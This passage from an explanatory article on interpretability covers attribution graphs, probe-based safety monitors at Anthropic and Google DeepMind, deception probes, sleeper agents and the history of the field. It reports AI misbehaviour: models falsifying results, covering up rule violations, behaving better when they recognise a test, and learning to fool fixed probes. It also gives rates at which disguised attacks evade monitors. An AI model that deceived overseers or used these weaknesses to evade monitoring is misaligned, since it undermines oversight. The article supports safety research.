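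In a broader test on 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The same changes produced similar responses in the copy and the original model one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. The researchers also hold attention constant during the intervention, so the effect along a single arrow is, in their words, "nearly forced to be confirmed". Indirect effects are a better test. If the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should also weaken C. The researchers often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.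 The successful cases are therefore better evidence for the general outline of a mechanism than for the strength of each arrow.

### Open tools and work in 2026

Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools to other researchers, with a library developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of its Fellows program. According to its PyPI page, the *circuit-tracer* library computes and displays attribution graphs and lets users test features by setting them to chosen values. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

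Anthropic's Jacobian lens of July 2026 also uses gradients between internal activations. It averages them over many texts, whereas an attribution graph traces one output on a single prompt.

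## Probes as safety monitors at AI laboratories

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. A company that wants to stop people from using its model to plan cyberattacks or make weapons has to judge every request, so it needs a much faster method. It can have a second language model read all the traffic, but that is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet.

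A probe avoids nearly all of this computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with four billion weights takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The old objection that a probe shows only correlation matters less for monitoring, because a monitor has to classify requests correctly whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. But it also has to work on inputs unlike its training data, including those from people trying to evade it.

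### How a cascade works

Companies usually combine a probe with a larger classifier:

1. The probe scores every exchange from the model's activations.
2. If the score is low, the exchange continues and nothing else happens.
3. If the score is above a threshold, a larger classifier reads the text.
4. The classifier's score, alone or combined with the probe's, decides whether to block the exchange.

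The 2025 Anthropic study writes the cost as

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. If the probe costs 0.1 per cent as much as the main model, the classifier costs 25 per cent and $f$ is 5 per cent, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35 per cent. A false alarm from the probe costs only a second check, so the threshold can be low. A miss is more serious, because the larger classifier never sees the exchange.

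### Gemini and the problem of long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tried to use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe scores the activation at each token, then has to combine these scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest way is to average them, but this fails on long prompts. For example, if a harmful request of 10 tokens, each scoring 5, sits in a prompt of 100,000 tokens whose other tokens all score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

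Taking the maximum instead gives 5, but it also gives random errors more chances. If one harmless token in a million scores highly by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected therefore averages over short windows first and then takes the maximum:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

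Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the token's learned weight. A single odd token now has less influence, but a harmful passage of ten tokens still stands out.

| Method | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
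| Maximum over ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The overall error is a weighted average over several test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, with an overall error of 2.38 per cent, but was 22 times as expensive.

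In the paper's results table, the selected probe performed slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and better only than the cheaper Flash-Lite, although according to one caption the probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade in which the probe decided the clear positives and negatives and deferred the uncertain 8 per cent to Flash had a lower error than either alone. Some cascades beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though most of the error bars overlap.

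These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues note that they studied only requests, not the model's answers, and that their error bars were too large to recommend a single design. Their methods also did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The selected probe missed 42 per cent of requests in a test set of automatically disguised requests, and Flash missed 21 per cent.

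### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard mainly against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 version also monitors the answer while the model is writing it, which makes training harder. Each training exchange has only one label, harmful or harmless. Two exchanges may start with the same innocent question and differ only later, so an ordinary training loss would push the probe towards a 50 per cent verdict on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position by

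$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's logit averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ is 1. If three positions have averaged logits of −4, −4 and 4, the last one gets 99.9 per cent of the weight. The probe can then call the innocent beginning harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a lot.

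On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information, this probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The final system uses

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

for exchanges that the probe passes on. With a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier can overrule the probe's suspicion.

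Anthropic has published differing figures for this system. The figures below are from the January 2026 preprint, which reports compute use relative to the previous generation of classifiers. The last column is the number of serious failures that hired testers found.

| System | Computing cost | Production requests flagged | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
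| One classifier reading whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it makes the system cheaper to run. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic for further checking. The final system flagged more requests than the two before it. The evidence that it is harder to defeat is thin, because testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, and the preceding system's failure rate would have produced an average of only 1.7 in the same number.

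Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the same system, reports that the system adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The post describes the 0.05 per cent figure as the rate of refusals for harmless queries, whereas the preprint counts all flagged requests. Both compare the figure with 0.38 per cent for the first classifiers, which implies a much larger improvement than the table shows.

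Anthropic also describes probes in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its safeguards against cyber misuse rely on probes and on restricting access to vetted partners. The probes sort requests into three categories: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk work such as developing exploits, and work that is often harmless, such as finding vulnerabilities. For this release, Anthropic used the probes to monitor requests without blocking them, so that defenders could use the model freely, but it planned to block the first category and much of the second in generally available models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a generally available model, Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers still block some harmless requests. The card's summary does not separate probes from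 other classifiers.

### Probes for deception

A probe for deception is harder to build than one for dangerous requests, because whoever labels the examples has to know when the model is deceiving. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by studying "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. They subtracted the average activation on one prompt from the average on a contrasting prompt, and used the resulting direction to detect when a model was about to misbehave. The same direction worked for sleeper agents with different hidden goals, but only if they came from the same base model. Deception that researchers have trained into a model may also be easier to detect than deception that arises on its own.

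In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probes' AUROC on new cases of strategic deception as 0.96 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many with far too many false alarms, so even these scores do not show that the probes are almost ready for use.

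*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified results in records of Gemini models working with software tools. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the records that contained falsification, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. Even these false-alarm rates may be too high for long tasks. If errors on different turns are independent, a harmless task of 20 turns has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the 2 per cent setting. The probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the Gemini records, so it tests whether falsification is recognizable from the record, not whether Gemini's own activations reveal it.

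Other results depend heavily on the training examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 models were fragile when the training texts were all in one style. Training on more varied styles raised the AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance to the system prompt. Choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit unless the developer knows in advance which type to expect, because the probes were chosen after the results were known.

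Some deception probes do worse than guessing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a score of 0.374 for models instructed to deceive. These models may still represent the truth. If every training example is honest, the model's answer is always the true answer, and the probe may learn to detect what the model will say instead of what is true. Such a probe is systematically wrong when the model lies.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

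In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders outperformed ordinary methods on some of 113 classification datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not reliably improve the results. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels. They had looked promising for monitors because a detector built on a few readable features might need fewer examples and rely less on accidental cues. The researchers made the tasks difficult in ways that were supposed to favour autoencoders, with few examples, rare classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data.

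Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in prompts. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features fit the training data but did worse on new kinds of prompt. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority, and several of its members went on to develop the Gemini probes.

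*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora, Christopher Potts and colleagues at Stanford, compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them. The difference between average activations with and without a concept was among the best detectors, and prompting was the best way to steer. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' features, so inaccurate descriptions may account for part of their poor performance.

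The autoencoder-based detectors in the first two comparisons also learned from labelled examples, so a lack of labels alone does not explain their poor results. But all three studies started with a known concept. A probe cannot search for a problem nobody has thought to label, and autoencoder features may still help find such problems. One Anthropic system card lists sparse autoencoder features among the tools for investigating a model before release. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that features associated with concealment were active while early versions of the model covered up rule violations.

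### Alarming words and thresholds that do not transfer

A probe for harmful requests may respond to alarming words instead of harmful intent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions share the same vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On types of prompts not used in training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that read only the text.

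On an independent set, the probes' lead shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model. They flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, but 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in the other set, because the toxic prompts received lower scores. The laboratories train on far more examples, so their error rates may be much lower, but they face the same problem whenever the traffic changes.

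Replacing the model caused less trouble. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two later models trained from the same base. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In a simple geometric model, a probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two groups after a rotation by an angle $\theta$, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. Where the direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's direction, where it has no effect on the score.

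### Training a model against its probe

If a probe can detect deception, a developer might be tempted to train the model until the probe stops reporting it. Critics object that the model may learn to fool the probe and keep deceiving, which would also destroy the monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each token with activation $h$ and probe score $z(h)$, training penalized

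$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h)\big)$$

A suspicious token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and a token with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests.

The critics were right about fixed probes. The penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests, because training had moved their activations across the probe's boundary without changing their behaviour. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, behaviour improved too. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, one model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several at once.

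The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models. These had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training, so the models had not hidden the information from every linear probe. As a side effect, the models trained against harmfulness rarely refused openly and instead produced garbled text or reinterpreted the request, in one case answering a question about bombs with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The experiments used light fine-tuning and leave open whether stronger training would hide deception from new probes as well.

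## How the academic and laboratory communities met

The probes that now screen requests to Claude and Gemini use a method that academic language researchers had adopted by 2016. For several years, those researchers and the people who called their own work mechanistic interpretability studied similar models with similar methods but rarely read each other's work.

### From images to language

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the company's version of the history. In his account, Chris Olah began his research programme at Google and continued it at OpenAI. The Circuits articles, which Olah and colleagues published there between March 2020 and April 2021, were about image classifiers. When Olah and Amodei left to start Anthropic, they decided to apply the approach to language models, and in 2021 the company's researchers developed the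 mathematics and software for it. That December, they published the framework that describes a transformer's residual stream. The paper compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

This aim was new to image researchers, because most of their interpretability work produced saliency maps. Language researchers had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally and mainly studied attention, probes, single neurons and the geometry of activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued this work on language.

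By then, the older community was well established. In 2018, it held the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks that process language, which soon became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020, the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference. Vig and colleagues published their mediation analysis of GPT-2 before Anthropic's first paper on transformers appeared.

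### Why they missed each other

This was partly because machine learning researchers paid little attention to language research. Saphra counted citations in the 2020 papers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. More than three times as many papers cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Someone who came to language models from image research could easily have missed the ACL literature.

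Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding its internals would reduce the danger. From 2021, a training programme called MATS became a main route into the field for people without a machine learning background. ACL researchers more often came from linguistics or language engineering, and many wanted to know what networks learn about grammar.

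The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their results on blogs, internet forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some safety researchers argued against publishing because they feared that a better understanding of models would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many academics did not know this community existed, while mechanistic researchers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. ACL's rules on preprints also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting papers, until the rules were changed.

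A literature search would not have helped much. In 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* described the most accessible introductions as scattered over blogs and lists. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 960 works from 2024 on interpretable machine learning, but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". The second number is too low as a measure of activity, because the database leaves out blogs and many relevant papers don't use the term. Popular guides to the mechanistic literature, in turn, often started with work from 2021 or 2022 and so left out most research on BERT.

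### "Mechanistic" as the name of a community

Because the methods overlapped so much, the word "mechanistic" began to describe people as well as research. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two cultural senses of the word in addition to its technical ones. In the narrow cultural sense, mechanistic interpretability is whatever the mechanistic community produces. They classify papers by whether the lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or AI safety community or through ACL. Two groups could therefore train the same probe on the same model, and only one of their papers would count as mechanistic.

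In the broad cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this sense partly to incentives. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, charities concerned with AI risk had given millions of dollars in grants for it, and academics who adopted the label could join a conversation that was attracting attention. As a result, readers can no longer tell from the word "mechanistic" in a paper's title whether the researchers tested a causal mechanism.

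Mechanistic interpretability was hard to separate from other interpretability research by method. Nanda's influential guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), listed saliency maps, integrated gradients, probing, concept activation vectors and ROME under "Non-MI Techniques". Within a few years, mechanistic researchers, including Nanda, had adopted gradient attribution.

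### The dispute over credit

The clearest case concerns activation patching. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda's guide classified it as a mechanistic technique and credited it to the 2022 ROME paper. But Vig and colleagues had used it on neural networks in 2020, as had Geiger and colleagues. The guide also classified ROME itself as non-mechanistic, although the ROME paper relies on patching. Yonatan Belinkov worked on both ROME and the paper by Vig and colleagues, so one of the earlier researchers shared in the credit, but a reader who relied on the guide would have missed the earlier experiments.

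Representation engineering, a method for reading and steering concepts such as honesty, is another case. When Andy Zou and colleagues published it in 2023, Belinkov welcomed the work but objected that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the preceding five years. Language researchers had been doing arithmetic with word vectors since 2013, showing for example that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Giulianelli and colleagues had followed up probes with interventions in 2018, and Subramani and colleagues had published steering vectors in 2022. These precedents make the general idea much less new, though they do not make the 2023 experiments on large chat models redundant.

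In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made a similar complaint from inside the safety community. One of his examples was superposition. Since at least 2012, machine learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations, in which single units mix several properties of the input. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described the vector of an ambiguous word as a superposition of its meanings. Casper found that Olah's articles from 2017 and 2020 hardly discussed the work on entanglement, but that Anthropic's 2022 paper on toy models of superposition covered earlier research much more thoroughly.

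Casper also criticized the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels, for ignoring the literature on probes. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that the method could detect a random word in the prompt instead of the truth. Hewitt and Liang had introduced control tasks in 2019 to address a related problem, and a similar check might have exposed this one sooner.

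Saphra and Wiegreffe write that mechanistic researchers also repeated debates academics had already had about whether correlations are enough, whether single neurons are the right thing to study, and how flexible a probe may be. For example, sparse autoencoders face the same criticism that probes did, that the model may not use what they find.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, as both have published in the older community, and some of their evidence comes from social media posts. The order of publication doesn't depend on their view, but it shows only who was first, not that the later researchers copied anything. Independent discovery of the same method by two groups may strengthen the case for it, if someone notices and compares their results.

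### The case for a separate field

Olah wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which was a good reason for a separate field in image research but a weaker one in language research, where many academics were already studying the internals of models.

Nanda's reasons were partly about standards of evidence. In his account, researchers in explainable AI more often ask whether an explanation is useful to a user, while mechanistic researchers ask whether it accurately describes the model's computation. Mechanistic researchers also tend to choose one model and one task and try to understand the computation completely. But Nanda called these differences fuzzy and warned readers that he was biased. He wrote that the field "mostly feels distinct" to him in its culture, its taste in research and the kinds of evidence people care about.

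The newcomers did ask new questions. Researchers studying induction heads examined pairs of heads that work together instead of single heads, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this work excited academics too. Research on circuits extended the approach to whole chains of components. Mechanistic researchers were also particularly interested in separating the meanings of polysemantic units, and Anthropic's 2023 results with sparse autoencoders led many other groups to try them.

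They also built tools that made experiments easier. Nanda's TransformerLens library loads an open language model, stores all its activations and lets the user change them. He also trained a set of small models for practice, some with only one attention layer, and released about 200 snapshots of each from different points in training. When he appeared on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, he was working independently on such resources and was about to join Google DeepMind. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with the field's new popularity, despite the confusion it also caused.

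### Joint papers, workshops and benchmarks

Contact increased in 2023. Mechanistic researchers began to publish at machine learning conferences, and the organizers of BlackboxNLP invited some of them to a panel on the divide between the two communities. Nanda conceded on the panel that his community's new interest in peer review had not extended to specialist language venues. In late 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations.

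New workshops made it easier for the two communities to meet. The organizers of the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, in 2024, included Mor Geva, who had described MLP layers as memories, and Atticus Geiger, who had developed causal abstraction for neural networks. Nanda also helped organize it, as did Lawrence Chan, who had led the work on causal scrubbing. In the same year, David Bau, Max Tegmark and others started a regional workshop series in New England.

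Many of the same people co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues released in January 2025. Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote it with Bau and Eric Todd of Northeastern, Geiger, Casper, and researchers from MIT and Harvard. Their collaboration shows that academics and laboratory researchers could agree on a research agenda, but not how much each group had drawn on the other's work.

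Later projects show more directly how methods moved:

- Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe helped create the MIB benchmark, and BlackboxNLP hosted the 2025 competition on the same problems.
- Michael Hanna, who had published circuit studies in 2023 and 2024, later co-developed Anthropic's open circuit-tracing library.
- Nanda worked on relevance patching with researchers in Berlin, where relevance propagation originated.

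Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the outcome as a productive dialogue in which both sides re-evaluated their methods. But their account overstates how alike the two communities were, because it says both aimed at AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the communities shared curiosity and a sense of social responsibility, but attribute the concern with catastrophic risk mainly to the mechanistic side. They also warned in 2024 that the safety community might lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its resources.

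### The turn to simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team partly changed direction in 2025. In March it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Late in the year, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests that can be run on today's models and should track the real goal.

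The team's main example came from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because the model often recognized that it was being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's pivot, Nanda explained that Anthropic's researchers then took the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests.

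The model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases, which showed that the original score of zero was misleading. The rate in ordinary use could be different, because the intervention only partly removed the awareness and could have had side effects. The method is the same subtraction that academics and safety researchers had used to find directions for truth and honesty. Nanda stressed that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it.

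The team also criticized its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it had tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with few active features, without knowing how much error would be acceptable in practice. Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of that year and much more once the team compared autoencoders with simpler methods on specific tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only after these have failed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in July 2025, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he had listed as non-mechanistic in 2022.

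The team acknowledged ideas from both academia and the safety community, and said its new programme was broader than mechanistic interpretability. The work would still count as mechanistic interpretability in the narrow cultural sense, since the same people were doing it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate research agenda and includes Nanda and Been Kim among the names connected with it. Kim's group at Google had introduced concept activation vectors in 2018.

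One reply to the announcement objected to the change, arguing that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have predicted their uses. The team had allowed for such work, but recommended limiting the time spent on it and then checking the results on a proxy task. It also did not rule out that more ambitious projects might eventually succeed.

Anthropic kept the more ambitious goal. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company was "doubling down on interpretability" and wanted to use it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Its researchers published attribution graphs that year and the Jacobian lens in July 2026, while other teams at the company added probes to its safeguards.
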